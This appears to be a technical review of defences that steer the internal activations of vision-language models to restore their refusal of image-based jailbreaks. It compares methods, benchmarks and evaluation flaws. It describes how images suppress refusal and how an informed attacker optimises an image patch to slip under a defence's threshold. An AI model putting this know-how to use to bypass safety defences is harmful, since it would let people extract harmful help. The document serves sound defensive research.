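# Direction-based inference-time defences for vision-language models, and why none is best on every model

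## How images reach the language model, and what it means to steer along a direction

A vision-language model (VLM) is a language model that takes images as well as text. People use VLMs to read charts, describe photographs or answer questions about scanned pages. Developers train them, like text-only chat models, to refuse requests for harmful help, but the models refuse less reliably when a request comes with an image. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to comply with a harmful request it would otherwise refuse, and many known jailbreaks use images.

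Direction-based inference-time defences push a model's internal state along a chosen direction while it processes a request, to restore its refusal of harmful requests. They don't require developers to retrain the model on safety examples or add warnings to the prompt. Researchers have proposed several such directions, mostly without comparing them. In *A Cross-Architecture Audit of Direction-Based Inference-Time Defences in Vision-Language Models*, Yin, Bodin and colleagues (2026) compared five candidate defences on five VLMs and found that none was best on every model. This variation is largely a matter of geometry, starting with what an image becomes inside a language model.

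### From image to activation

Most open VLMs have three parts. An image encoder, a neural network trained on pictures, cuts the image into patches and computes a vector (a list of numbers) for each. A connector, usually a small network, converts these vectors to the length the language decoder uses. The decoder takes the converted vectors and the vectors for the prompt's words as one sequence, and generates its answer one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. The image vectors occupy their own positions in that sequence and don't match any word in the decoder's vocabulary.

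The decoder in a VLM is usually a language model that was trained before the VLM was built. LLaVA-1.5-13B builds on Vicuna-13B, a text chat model, and other VLMs build on the Qwen or Mistral lines. Much of the model's training in refusal therefore took place on text, before any image encoder was attached. The defences discussed here are based on the premise that the decoder can still refuse, but that the image keeps this capacity from engaging. They therefore depend on how well the decoder was aligned on text. In *Understanding and Rectifying Safety Perception Distortion in VLMs*, Zou, Kang and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that their method, ShiftDC, is unlikely to help where that alignment is poor to begin with.

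Inside the decoder, every token position carries one vector of fixed length from the first layer to the last. Layers do not replace this vector; they add to it. In the notation of Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, slightly simplified, a layer takes the vector xᵢ at position i and computes

x̃ᵢ = xᵢ + Attn(x₁, …, xᵢ)

xᵢ(next layer) = x̃ᵢ + MLP(x̃ᵢ)

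Attn, the attention step, gathers information from position i and the positions before it. MLP, a small feed-forward network, transforms the vector at position i alone. The running sum is called the residual stream, and its value at one layer and position is called an activation. After the final layer, the model turns the activation at the last position into a probability for every possible next token.

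Each layer adds to the activation rather than replacing it, so a change made at layer 16 carries into every later layer unless those layers add something that cancels it. Each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions, so only the last input position can draw on the whole prompt, both image and text, before the model picks the first word of its reply. Most methods in this field therefore work with the activation of the last input token, which consists of 4,096 numbers in LLaVA-1.5-7B and 1,536 in Qwen2-VL-2B. Yin and colleagues probe each of their five models at an early, a middle and a late layer, which gives fifteen combinations of model and layer, or cells.

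The quantity on which everything else rests is the image-induced shift. Run a prompt with its image, run a text-only version of the same prompt, and subtract the second activation from the first:

Δh = h(with image) − h(text only)

Researchers construct the text-only version of a prompt in different ways. In some test sets the harmful content is in the image, so deleting the image also removes the harm. Zou and colleagues therefore replace the image with a caption written by the VLM, so that the two versions have roughly the same content. Yin and colleagues run the prompt without an image and keep only the safety prompts that the model refuses in that form. As a result, "shift" means something slightly different in each paper.

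### Directions, and the case of refusal

A direction is a vector considered for where it points. The usual way to find one is a difference of means. Collect two sets of prompts that differ in one respect, average the activations over each set, and subtract:

r = mean(set A) − mean(set B)

Whatever the two sets share cancels out, leaving the intended difference between them and any other differences, such as topic or length. Estimating a direction this way for a given model and layer is called calibration. It takes little data, commonly a few dozen prompts per set.

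Researchers compare two directions by their cosine, which is the dot product divided by the product of the two lengths. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for opposite ones. In thousands of dimensions, nearly all pairs of random vectors are almost perpendicular. Yin and colleagues estimate their expected absolute cosine at about 0.013 for a model the size of LLaVA-1.5-7B. A cosine of 0.4 is therefore far larger than chance would produce, although it would look weak as a correlation.

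Refusal became the best-known case through Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They worked with 13 open text-only chat models of up to 72 billion parameters. For each model they took the difference of means between harmful and harmless instructions and looked for one direction that passes two tests. Adding it to the activations, x′ = x + r, should make the model refuse harmless requests. Projecting it out should make the model answer harmful ones:

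x′ = x − (r̂ · x) r̂

Here r̂ is r rescaled to length one, and r̂ · x measures how far the activation extends along it. If adding a direction produces refusal and removing it suppresses refusal, the direction has a causal role. A difference between refused and answered prompts along the direction would not be enough to show this, because it could be a by-product of refusal. They found a direction that passed both tests in each of the 13 models.

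Arditi and colleagues offered this as an existence proof, not as a method for finding the best direction. They left open whether the direction stands for "this is harmful" or "I will refuse".

Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, distinguished a model's representation of harmfulness from its representation of refusal. Chat models wrap each user message in a template, which places a few fixed tokens after the instruction. Activations at the last token of the instruction cluster by whether the request is harmful, while those at the template tokens that follow cluster by whether the model refuses. Deleting those template tokens lowered refusal of harmful instructions from 100% to 85.3% in Llama-2-7B, and from 96% to 58.9% in Llama-3-8B. Steering along either direction can lead to refusal, so the two are easily confused, but they led to opposite behaviour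 in a task designed to separate them. The literature review in *Minionese* (2026), a multilingual safety benchmark, concludes that a jailbreak can suppress refusal while the internal signal of harm survives. This is encouraging for defences that try to restore refusal by changing activations. However, a direction calibrated at the last token of the full prompt is probably closer to "refuse" than to "harmful".

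Later work suggests that more than a single direction controls refusal. Wollschläger and colleagues searched for directions by gradient descent instead of averaging. They began with a random vector and adjusted it until adding it caused refusal, removing it caused compliance, and answers to harmless prompts stayed the same. They found cones of directions, spanned by up to five perpendicular vectors, in which every direction controls refusal. Projecting out a difference-of-means direction lowers a model's accuracy on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, but the drop was 40% smaller on average with the optimised directions. Most VLM defences rely on a difference of means, which finds a direction that works but not necessarily the best one.

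Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, calibrated separate directions for eleven categories of refusal, among them hate speech, requests for unqualified advice, and questions too incomplete to answer. On Gemma-2-9B the cosines between these directions were typically 0.4 to 0.6, and a few pairs were close to perpendicular. Yet steering along any of them had nearly the same effect. Refusals of both harmful and benign prompts rose, and mainly the wording of the refusals differed. Removing directions had less uniform effects. With the safety direction projected out, models still refused roughly 30 to 50% of the prompts in categories unrelated to safety. For a defence, which needs to induce refusal rather than remove it, the steering result suggests that quite different directions can act as the same control, with the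 same increase in needless refusals.

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), which covers three small models, gives narrower support for the original claim. Translating the refusal direction into vocabulary yields words that begin refusals, such as "Regret" and "As", and a single push along the direction made every reply from two of the models begin with such a word. These results are only indirect evidence about what follows the opening.

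### Four ways to edit an activation

After choosing a direction, one must still decide what to do with it. Papers use "removing" a direction to mean different operations, and an example with three numbers instead of 4,096 shows how much the results differ.

Suppose a harmful request has the activation (1, 2, 1) as text alone and (4, 1, 4) with an image. The shift is then (3, −1, 3). Let the safety direction be (1, 0, 0), so that a higher first number means the request registers as safer, and the other two numbers represent everything else, including the content of the image. The image raises the first number from 1 to 4, so the request now registers as safer than its text alone would.

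| Operation | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Subtract the whole shift | (4, 1, 4) − (3, −1, 3) | (1, 2, 1) |
| Remove the shift's safety component | (4, 1, 4) − (3, 0, 0) | (1, 1, 4) |
| Project out the activation's whole safety component | (4, 1, 4) − (4, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 4) |
| Subtract a vector of the shift's length along an average direction | (4, 1, 4) − 4.36 × (0.6, 0, 0.8) | about (1.38, 1, 0.51) |

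Subtracting the whole shift restores the text-only activation exactly. This returns the safety signal to its value before the image was added, but it also removes all image information at this layer and position. Real models may lose less than the example implies. If the edit changes only the last position, later layers can still get visual information from the image positions through attention.

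Removing the shift's safety component is the operation in ShiftDC. Zou and colleagues project the shift m onto the safety direction s,

proj(m) = (m · s / ‖s‖²) s

which here gives (3, 0, 0), and subtract only that. The first number returns to its text-only value of 1, and the other two keep the values that the image gave them.

Projecting out the activation's whole safety component has almost the same formula as removing the shift's component, but it sets the first number to 0 whatever it was before. Arditi and colleagues used this operation to suppress refusal. Suppose a second, harmless request has a first number of 6 without an image and 9 with one, the same rise of 3. Removing the shift's component returns the harmful request to 1 and the harmless one to 6. Projecting out sets both to 0, which erases the difference that the decoder needs to refuse one and answer the other. Projecting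 out can therefore disable a mechanism, but it makes little sense as a way to restore one.

The fourth operation is the one in the audit. Yin and colleagues average the shifts of many calibration prompts and rescale the average to length one. For each new prompt, they multiply this direction by the length of the prompt's own shift and subtract the product from the activation. In the example, that length is √(9 + 1 + 9), or about 4.36. The result is close to the text-only activation but not equal to it. The first number stays a little high, the third overshoots, and the second does not change because the average direction, (0.6, 0, 0.8), is zero there.

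Tying the length to the prompt's own shift makes the defences comparable. The strength of an edit is hard to compare across models. Joad and colleagues, for example, steered with a coefficient of 100 on Gemma-2-9B and 2.5 on Llama-3-8B, both along directions of length one. When the length is equal, any difference between two defences on the same prompt must come from the direction. However, the audit applies the same operation to every direction, so the versions it tests can differ from the original methods. ShiftDC, for instance, removes a component of the shift and has no fixed length to subtract, but the audit applies its own operation to a direction modelled on ShiftDC.

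Directions can also be confusing because papers define them with opposite signs. Arditi and colleagues' direction points from harmless to harmful, while Zou and colleagues' points from unsafe to safe. Adding the first to an activation or subtracting the second therefore pushes it broadly the same way, towards refusal.

### The test sets and the assumed attacker

Researchers need to test a defence on harmful requests, to see whether it restores refusal, and on ordinary questions about images, to see how much it impairs normal use. For harmful requests, some papers report the refusal rate and others the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer. Zou and colleagues count an attack as successful if the response contains no stock refusal phrase.

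Four collections supply the harmful prompts. FigStep has 520 items, each with the harmful request written inside the image. HADES pairs harmful instructions with images made to conceal or reinforce the harm. JailBreakV is much larger and consists mostly of jailbreaks written for text-only models and later paired with images. MM-SafetyBench holds 5,040 examples in 13 scenarios, each with a generated picture, an image of text, or an image combining the two. The audit draws eleven attack settings from these collections. In its breakdown by benchmark, 410 of the 887 scored prompts come from MM-SafetyBench and 99 from HADES.

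An average score on MM-SafetyBench also combines two different kinds of scenario. Eight scenarios, such as fraud and malware, involve clearly harmful content. The other five cover political lobbying, government decisions, and legal, financial and health advice, where a "safe" answer means declining to take a political position or admitting to having no professional credentials. LLaVA-1.5-7B fails on 82 to 97% of the prompts in these five even when they are given as plain text, so a defence that restores the decoder's text-only behaviour can hardly improve on that. Zou and colleagues left the five scenarios out when they calibrated their safety direction but included them in their overall averages.

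To measure utility, the audit uses MMBench, a set of multiple-choice questions about images. On the English questions, LLaVA-1.5-7B scores 68.9% with the image and 33.2% without it, so a defence that wiped out the picture would clearly lower the score. Zou and colleagues use MME and MM-Vet. MME has 2,374 yes-or-no questions on perception and reasoning. Each image has one question with the answer "yes" and one with the answer "no", which penalises a model that always gives the same answer. MM-Vet requires free-form answers, which GPT-4 grades. Of the three sets, it is the closest to ordinary use, and its scores depend most on the grader.

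Yin and colleagues assume a weak attacker, who supplies a jailbreak image but does not adapt to the defence and does not know the calibrated direction, the prompts used to find it, or the layer being edited. The defender can read and change activations while the model runs, which restricts these methods to models with open weights and to companies that run their own models. An attacker who knew the direction could look for images that shift activations mostly in other directions. Yin and colleagues mention this possibility but do not measure it.

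## Removing the whole shift an image causes

The simplest proposal is to remove the entire shift that an image causes in the decoder's activations. The decoder learned from text to refuse harmful requests, and an image moves its activations outside the region covered by that training, so moving them back should restore the refusals. If so, the defence doesn't require identifying which part of the shift does the damage or collecting examples of jailbreaks.

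### How much refusal an image removes

In *Unraveling and Mitigating Safety Alignment Degradation of Vision-Language Models*, Liu, Shang and colleagues (2024) gave models each harmful query in five forms: with its original image, with a blank image, with the original image buried in random noise, with a caption instead of an image, and alone. Their main test set, VLSafe, pairs 1,110 malicious queries with harmless pictures that aren't needed to answer them. A separate language model judged the answers. LLaVA-1.5-7B answered unsafely on 1.91% of the queries alone, 5.52% with a caption and 61.53% with the original image. With a blank image the rate was 56.87%, so most of the increase cannot come from what the picture shows.

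The activations divide in the same way. When Liu and colleagues plotted the last input token's activation at the top layer, inputs with any image, even a blank one, formed a separate group from the text-only inputs. *Bootstrapping LLM Robustness for VLM Safety via Reducing the Pretraining Modality Gap* (2025) reports that models with a wider gap between image and text representations gave more unsafe answers, with a correlation of 0.71 after fine-tuning and 0.78 when the gap was measured at pretraining. This fits the theory, but models with narrower gaps may also have been trained better in other ways.

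Yin and colleagues found large losses in newer models too. With a jailbreak image, refusal fell from 100% to 16–26% in the two LLaVA models, Qwen2-VL-2B and Pixtral-12B, and to 32–42% in Qwen2.5-VL-7B. They tested only prompts that the model refused as text, so these falls probably overstate the loss on harmful prompts in general.

A rival explanation comes from *How Does Vision-Language Adaptation Impact the Safety of Vision Language Models?*, in which Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) found that training a language model to handle images makes it less safe even when the training data is harmless. This damage is in the weights, so returning an activation to its text-only state would not repair it. The damage seems to be minor on VLSafe, because LLaVA's decoder had undergone this training and still failed on only 1.91% of the text queries. It may matter more on Liu and colleagues' other test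 set, JailbreakLLMs, which pairs 330 text jailbreaks with photographs. There the 7B model failed on 12.73% of the prompts as text and 21.52% with images, so the image accounts for less than half of the failures.

### CMRM, step by step

Liu and colleagues' defence is called CMRM (Cross-Modality Representation Manipulation). It assumes that the activation for a query x with an image is the sum of two parts:

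h(x, img) = h\*(x, img) + α [h(x, img′) − h(x)]

Here img′ is a meaningless image, such as a blank one, and h\* is an ideal activation that contains the picture's content but stays in the region the decoder knows from text. The bracket is the image-induced shift of the meaningless image, and α, between 0 and 1, is the amount of it that the real prompt suffers. Rearranging gives the correction, which is equation 3 in the paper:

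h\*(x, img) = h(x, img) + α [h(x) − h(x, img′)]

In the per-sample version, the defender runs each incoming query twice more, once as text and once with the meaningless image. At every layer, the defender takes the last input token's activation in the text run, subtracts its activation in the image run, and uses the difference to correct the activation of the real prompt. The dataset-level version avoids the extra passes by collecting these differences in advance from a set of example prompts. Each layer's fixed vector is the first principal component of the differences, the direction along which they vary most. The examples were a fifth of each safety test set plus some ordinary image questions.

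The equations do not quite describe this procedure. Equation 5 defines the correction vector as v = h(x) − h(x, img′), but equation 6 subtracts v, whereas equation 3 adds it. As written, equation 6 would push the activation further from text. The peer-reviewed version (Liu, Shang and colleagues, 2025) has the same mismatch. The experiments probably used the sign in equation 3. If the prompt's own image is blank and α is 1, equation 3 returns exactly the text-only activation, so the per-sample version should perform about as well as text alone. It did on VLSafe, where LLaVA-1.5-7B's unsafe rate with blank images fell from 56.87% to 1.24%, compared with 1.91% for the text queries.

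A separate problem is that the principal component may not point along the average shift. Suppose two prompts shift by (3, 1, 0) and (3, −1, 0), so the average shift is (3, 0, 0). Principal component analysis normally subtracts the average first, which leaves (0, 1, 0) and (0, −1, 0). The first component is then (0, 1, 0), perpendicular to the shift the method is meant to remove. Without the subtraction, the component would be (1, 0, 0), which has the right direction but length one instead of three. Its sign is also arbitrary. The formula doesn't specify whether to subtract the average or how to set the component's length and sign, so anyone reimplementing the dataset-level version from the paper has to guess.

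Even so, the measured effect was large. The table shows the percentage of VLSafe queries that received an unsafe answer. ShareGPT4V is a third model built on Vicuna, like the LLaVA models.

| Model | Text query alone | With image | Dataset-level CMRM | Per-sample CMRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 1.91 | 61.53 | 5.41 | 3.15 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 0.68 | 31.80 | 4.95 | 0.79 |
| ShareGPT4V | 4.13 | 57.09 | 1.91 | 1.46 |

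For comparison, fine-tuning LLaVA-1.5-7B on a curated safety dataset lowered the rate to between 0.23% and 2.03%, depending on the recipe. Removing the shift did little harm to ordinary use. On ScienceQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions, the 7B model's accuracy fell from 68.03% to 65.89% with the dataset-level version and 66.14% with the per-sample version, while the 13B model's stayed within half a point of its original 73.10%.

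ShareGPT4V with CMRM is safer than ShareGPT4V on text alone. The same is true of the 7B model on JailbreakLLMs, where the per-sample version of CMRM cut the unsafe rate to 4.55%, compared with 12.73% for text alone. Restoring text-only behaviour would not make a model safer than it is on text, so the correction may also push the model towards refusal directly, or make some answers too muddled to be harmful.

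The results depend a good deal on α and on which layers the method corrects. Liu and colleagues found that an α of about 1.0 worked best for the dataset-level version. Larger values sometimes lowered the unsafe rate further but made the models too cautious to be useful. The researchers also needed to correct nearly every layer. In this experiment, the unsafe rate for LLaVA-1.5-7B was 4.32% with all 32 layers corrected, 10.18% with layers 4 to 28 and 16.94% with layers 5 to 24.

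### The audit's version

Whole-shift subtraction in the audit is a simpler relative of CMRM. Yin and colleagues calibrate on ordinary benign images instead of blank ones, average the shifts instead of taking a principal component, and edit a single layer:

h̃(x) = h(x) − α ‖Δh(x)‖ d̂

Here d̂ is the average shift scaled to length one, ‖Δh(x)‖ is the length of the prompt's own shift, and α is normally 1. Averaging removes the ambiguities of sign and direction in CMRM's dataset-level version. The audit gives the label "CMRM-like" to a different defence, which uses the difference between text prompts that the model refused and text prompts that it answered. Liu and colleagues don't use that contrast, so whole-shift subtraction is the closest of the audit's five candidates to what they proposed.

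The defender can calibrate on benign images alone, without jailbreak examples, because both kinds of image move activations in nearly the same direction. The cosine similarity between the two average shifts was at least 0.75 in all fifteen cells, and 0.95 at the middle layer of LLaVA-1.5-7B. Yin and colleagues used 50 to 97 benign-image prompts per cell, and calibration took minutes on one GPU.

At inference, the defence subtracts one stored vector. However, finding the length of the prompt's own shift takes an extra pass without the image to get the text-only activation. A defender can avoid this pass by using the average length from calibration. Yin and colleagues used the average when they measured accuracy on ordinary questions, but each prompt's own length when they measured refusal, so the accuracy and refusal results in their trade-off come from slightly different edits.

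An α of 1 may not be the best strength. On 40 jailbreak prompts, editing the middle layer of LLaVA-1.5-7B raised refusal from 10% to 32.5% at α = 1, 57.5% at 1.5 and 72.5% at 2. Yin and colleagues describe a plateau between 1 and 1.5, but their figures rise steeply there. The test did not measure accuracy on ordinary questions, so the effect of a stronger edit on it is unknown. An edit to one layer may well need a larger α, given how much less effective CMRM became when Liu and colleagues left layers out.

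### Projecting the shift out

Han, Seol and colleagues (2026) argue in *Two Birds, One Projection* that the shift harms performance on ordinary tasks as well as safety, so removing it should improve both. They accept Liu and colleagues' two-part model of the activation but object to subtracting a fixed amount, because α varies between prompts and datasets. Their method, TBOP, instead projects out the shift's directions, which doesn't require estimating α.

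They first record the blank-image shifts of a calibration set drawn from MM-SafetyBench and MME. Singular value decomposition, a standard way of finding the main directions in a set of vectors, then yields 32 perpendicular directions that together account for 89% of the variance in the shifts. With these as the columns of a matrix V, the edit at the last input token of the final layer is

h̃ = (I − VVᵀ) h

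Like any projection, this also removes any component along those directions that came from the text alone. Han and colleagues justify the projection by assuming that the ideal activation has no component along those directions. They present this assumption as a lemma, but it does not follow from the two-part model.

Their first evidence for a shared cause is that the main shift direction for harmful prompts and the one for ordinary questions had a cosine similarity of about 0.6 in the models they compared. Pushing activations further along these directions led the model to give step-by-step answers to harmful queries. It also led the model to answer "no" to yes-or-no questions more and more often, in the extreme case every time. Random noise of the same size had much less effect.

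On LLaVA-1.6-7B, TBOP cut the attack success rate (ASR) from 38.86% to 5.09% on MM-SafetyBench and from 39.06% to 5.48% on HADES. It also raised the model's MME score from 1,715 to 1,870 and its ScienceQA accuracy from 57.2% to 63.1%. CMRM, calibrated on the same kind of prompts, lowered the ASR only to 25.02% on MM-SafetyBench and 32.30% on HADES, though it also raised the MME score, to 1,815.

Other results in the paper weaken the claim that both problems have a single cause. When Han and colleagues calibrated on MME questions alone, the attack success rate on MM-SafetyBench fell only from 38.56% to 36.54%. Calibrating on MM-SafetyBench alone lowered it to 7.10%. If one direction were responsible for both problems, calibrating on ordinary questions should have worked nearly as well. A good part of the safety gain must therefore come from something specific to harmful prompts or to the style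 of that benchmark.

TBOP edits the last input token at the final layer. No layer follows, so the edit can directly affect only the first token of the reply. That token often determines whether the reply opens as a refusal, and it can determine a yes-or-no answer. Han and colleagues also stop generation as soon as TBOP's output contains a phrase such as "I'm sorry", so a reply that apologised and then complied would end at the apology and look safe. Both features could be reasonable in a deployed product, but they make it harder to tell how much the model's handling of the request has changed. The benefit is not confined to one-word replies, since scores on MM-Vet, which requires longer answers, rose from 41.91 to 43.98.

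### What the shift carries besides the damage

An obvious objection to all these methods is that the shift they remove also carries information about what the image shows. A model that behaved as if there were no image would refuse more often, but it would be useless for questions about images.

To avoid removing the picture's content along with the shift, CMRM and TBOP calibrate on a blank image, which has no content, so the shift it causes should reflect only the presence of an image. The audit's version instead averages the shifts from many different pictures, whose contents largely cancel out. Benign and jailbreak images cause closely matching shifts, which Yin and colleagues take as a sign that the common direction mostly encodes "an image is present", with jailbreak images pushing further along it. All three methods also edit only the last position, so the picture's content is still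 available to the decoder at the image positions.

The accuracy figures support these replies, at least for short answers. CMRM lowered LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy on ScienceQA by about two points, and whole-shift subtraction lowered accuracy on English MMBench by at most 2.6 points in any cell. Longer answers have been tested less. On LLaVA-Bench-Coco, where GPT-4 grades free-form answers about photographs, the 7B model's score fell from 79.2 to 78.7 with dataset-level CMRM and to 77.3 with the per-sample version.

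The objection is stronger when the image carries the harm. In VLSafe, the malicious request is in the text and the image is irrelevant, which is the easiest case for a method that returns the model to its text-only state. In FigStep, the request is written inside the image, so a model that no longer takes the image into account has nothing to refuse. CMRM's weaker results on MM-SafetyBench and HADES, where images carry or reinforce much of the harm, are consistent with this concern, although Han and colleagues used a newer LLaVA model and a different judge, so the figures are not directly comparable with Liu and colleagues'. TBOP did much better on those two sets but was less effective against images that an attacker had optimised pixel by pixel to draw out abusive text. The harm comes from the content of these images, and a correction calibrated on blank images does little to counter it.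 On LLaVA-7B, TBOP lowered the average toxicity score only from 82.32 to 78.07 under the milder of two attacks.

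## Removing only the part of the shift tied to safety or to jailbreaks

An image shifts a model's activations in many ways, and probably only some of them weaken refusal. A defence that edits only those could preserve the information about the image's content. ShiftDC, JRS-Rem and VLM-Guard all attempt this, each with a different direction. The directions used by ShiftDC and JRS-Rem reflect different explanations of why an image makes a model comply with a harmful request. Either the activations no longer represent the request as harmful, or they still do and the model answers anyway.

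### Three directions and three edits

ShiftDC takes its direction from text. Zou and colleagues drew 160 harmful instructions from MM-SafetyBench and 160 harmless ones from LLaVA-Instruct-80k, part of LLaVA's training data. They replaced each image with a caption and, at every layer, computed the safety direction

s = mean(safe text) − mean(unsafe text)

At inference, the VLM first captions the new image, and a second pass over the captioned prompt gives the text-only activation. The defender then subtracts the part of the shift m that lies along s:

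ĥ = h(with image) − (m · s / ‖s‖²) s

In the audit's simplified "ShiftDC-like" candidate, Yin and colleagues contrast the shift from jailbreak images with the shift from benign ones. ShiftDC's extra passes raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's average response time on MM-SafetyBench from 0.34 to 0.60 seconds. ShiftDC worked best when it edited the layers from the middle onwards and worst when it edited all 32, whereas CMRM had to edit nearly every layer.

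JRS-Rem takes its direction from the model's behaviour. Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift*, started from harmful prompts with images and compared 50 that the model answered with 50 that it refused, all from HADES. The jailbreak direction at each layer is

d = (μ(answered) − μ(refused)) / ‖μ(answered) − μ(refused)‖

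where μ is the average activation. The text-only version of a prompt simply omits the image. JRS-Rem measures how far the resulting shift Δh extends along d, and removes that part if it makes up enough of the whole:

c = Δh · d

ĥ = h − c d, if c / ‖Δh‖ > 0.2

The ratio in the condition is the cosine between the shift and the jailbreak direction. This cosine tended to exceed 0.3 for harmful prompts that the model answered and to stay below 0.1 for benign prompts, so the method leaves most benign prompts unedited.

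The earlier numerical example shows how the two edits can differ. The harmful request had the activation (1, 2, 1) as text and (4, 1, 4) with its image. ShiftDC, using the safety direction (1, 0, 0), returned (1, 1, 4). If the jailbreak direction were (0, 0, 1), JRS-Rem would return (4, 1, 1). The model would still represent the request as safer than its text alone, but the third number, which is tied to compliance, would be back at its text-only value. In a real model the two directions may overlap.

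VLM-Guard, the method in *VLM-GUARD* (2025), also uses text but edits the whole activation, not the shift. It takes 64 pairs of generated "How to" questions, one harmful and one harmless in each pair, and subtracts the harmless activation from the harmful one. Singular value decomposition of these differences gives a few leading directions, which form the rows of a matrix V. The method projects them out of the activation, here a row vector:

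h′ = h − h VᵀV

As the earlier example showed, projecting out erases the difference between harmful and harmless requests that the decoder needs. The protection must therefore come from a further step, which applies only if the activation has a positive component along the leading direction. In that case g is 1, and otherwise 0:

h\* = h + α g h VᵀV

This step would add nothing if applied to h′, because h′ has no component left along V. It must use the original activation, so that it strengthens the harm signal only for prompts that register as harmful. The paper's introduction describes harmful queries as moving opposite to the safety direction, but its formula moves them along it. The condition also depends on the leading direction's sign, which the decomposition leaves arbitrary.

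### How much refusal they restore

The lowest failure rate to expect from a defence that restores text-only behaviour is the text-only rate. The table gives Zou and colleagues' attack success rates (ASR) in percent. The MM-SafetyBench columns use the combined images, which pair a generated picture with typed words. ECSO, a rival defence, replaces the image with a caption.

| Model | Text alone | With image | ECSO | ShiftDC | FigStep, no defence | FigStep, ShiftDC |
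|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 49.2 | 70.5 | 48.8 | 43.6 | 62.4 | 8.5 |
| LLaVA-1.6-34B | 35.2 | 58.4 | 36.3 | 34.6 | – | – |
| MiniGPT-4-7B | 52.7 | 72.4 | 53.6 | 44.6 | 12.5 | 6.3 |
| ShareGPT4V-7B | 46.6 | 69.7 | 47.7 | 46.2 | 28.7 | 9.2 |
| Qwen-VL-7B | 49.2 | 76.4 | 55.5 | 46.1 | 25.3 | 8.4 |

Qwen-VL-7B's text-only rates match LLaVA-1.5-7B's to the decimal in all 13 scenarios. This looks like a copying error, so the text-only floor for Qwen-VL-7B is unknown. On the other four models, ShiftDC reached the floor or went below it.

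The averages don't show how much ShiftDC's effect differs between the two kinds of scenario in MM-SafetyBench. For LLaVA-1.5-7B with the combined images, ShiftDC lowered the average from 53.3% to 10.3% in the eight clearly harmful scenarios. In the five scenarios on politics and professional advice, where the model also fails on text, the average fell only from 98.0% to 97.0%.

In the eight harmful scenarios, the share of questions answered with ShiftDC is well below the text-only average of 22.5%. Malware accounts for some of the difference, since the model answered 59.6% of the malware questions when they were given as text. But ShiftDC also beat ECSO on every model, even though ECSO gives the model the same captioned prompt that ShiftDC uses as its reference. This may be because ShiftDC's edits accumulate across layers. Zou and colleagues' code computes every shift before making any edit,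 and its example then edits layers 10 to 31. If it subtracts the full safety component at each layer, later edits remove something that earlier edits already removed.

The scoring could also overstate the method's effectiveness, because the list of refusal phrases includes "illegal", "avoid", "However" and "important to note". A response that gives harmful instructions and adds that they are illegal therefore counts as a refusal. Every column of the table is scored this way, but a defence that only added such warnings to harmful answers would be scored as fully successful.

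LLaVA-1.5-7B's performance on ordinary tasks barely changed. Its MME perception score stayed at 1,507.4, its MME reasoning score rose from 355.7 to 356.2, and its MM-Vet score fell from 30.5 to 30.4. ECSO lowered the MM-Vet score to 25.4, presumably because captions omit visual detail.

Wei and colleagues compared JRS-Rem with four other defences on three models and seven safety datasets. They checked each response with a shorter list of refusal phrases and two safety classifiers, and counted it as harmful if at least two of the three checks marked it as harmful. The next table gives their results for LLaVA-1.5-7B with combined images. AdaShield adds a fixed safety instruction to the prompt. "Text" means the request's wording is openly harmful, and "image" means the harm is only in the picture.

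| Defence | HADES, text | MM-SafetyBench, text | HADES, image | MM-SafetyBench, image | MM-Vet | MME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.9 | 81.4 | 67.0 | 67.2 | 32.1 | 1,754.9 |
| AdaShield | 29.0 | 35.3 | 35.2 | 45.8 | 27.3 | 1,292.3 |
| ECSO | 31.6 | 23.1 | 44.1 | 26.8 | 30.1 | 1,505.9 |
| ShiftDC | 72.9 | 45.7 | 60.4 | 38.3 | 30.0 | 1,573.0 |
| CMRM | 74.5 | 48.7 | 52.6 | 30.1 | 15.3 | 679.8 |
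| JRS-Rem | 12.4 | 11.7 | 35.3 | 19.1 | 31.6 | 1,754.9 |

JRS-Rem has the lowest ASR in three of the four safety columns and practically ties with AdaShield in the other, with almost no loss of utility. It also did well on the other two models, cutting the ASR on openly harmful HADES prompts from 71.7% to 2.1% in ShareGPT4V-7B and from 31.7% to 6.1% in InternVL-Chat-19B. CMRM did slightly better on ShareGPT4V-7B when the harm in MM-SafetyBench was in the image, with an ASR of 11.2% against 12.9% for JRS-Rem.

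The MM-SafetyBench column for image-borne harm is an independent check on ShiftDC, because it closely repeats Zou and colleagues' main test with a different judge. ShiftDC lowered the attack success rate (ASR) by 28.9 points there, compared with 26.9 in the original paper. It did much worse on HADES, perhaps partly because its safety direction came from MM-SafetyBench. However, JRS-Rem was not sensitive to the source of its direction in this way. Using jailbreak directions from MM-SafetyBench or RedTeam2K, a third set of harmful prompts, changed its ASR by at most 1.7 points on any of the three datasets.

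The CMRM figures are harder to accept. Wei and colleagues found that CMRM cut LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy on ScienceQA from 64.0% to 45.2%, whereas Liu and colleagues measured a loss of about two points on the same model. CMRM's published equations have contradictory signs, so the version in this comparison may not be the one its inventors ran. JRS-Rem's lead over CMRM is therefore uncertain, and less well supported than its lead over ShiftDC.

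Newer models had less room for improvement. Without a defence, Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered 11.1% of the openly harmful HADES prompts and Qwen3-VL-8B only 2.4%. JRS-Rem reduced these rates to 2.0% and 0.9%. It also lowered Qwen3-VL-8B's ScienceQA score by 1.5 points.

Wei and colleagues tested an attacker who knew the jailbreak directions, the threshold and the edit. This attacker optimised a patch covering the top quarter of the image to make the model comply while keeping the shift under the threshold. On 100 HADES examples, the ASR reached at most 14%. A patch designed without knowledge of the defence reached 12%, and 79% against the undefended model. One setting of the informed attack reached only 6%, less than the uninformed patch, so the optimisation probably didn't find the strongest patch.

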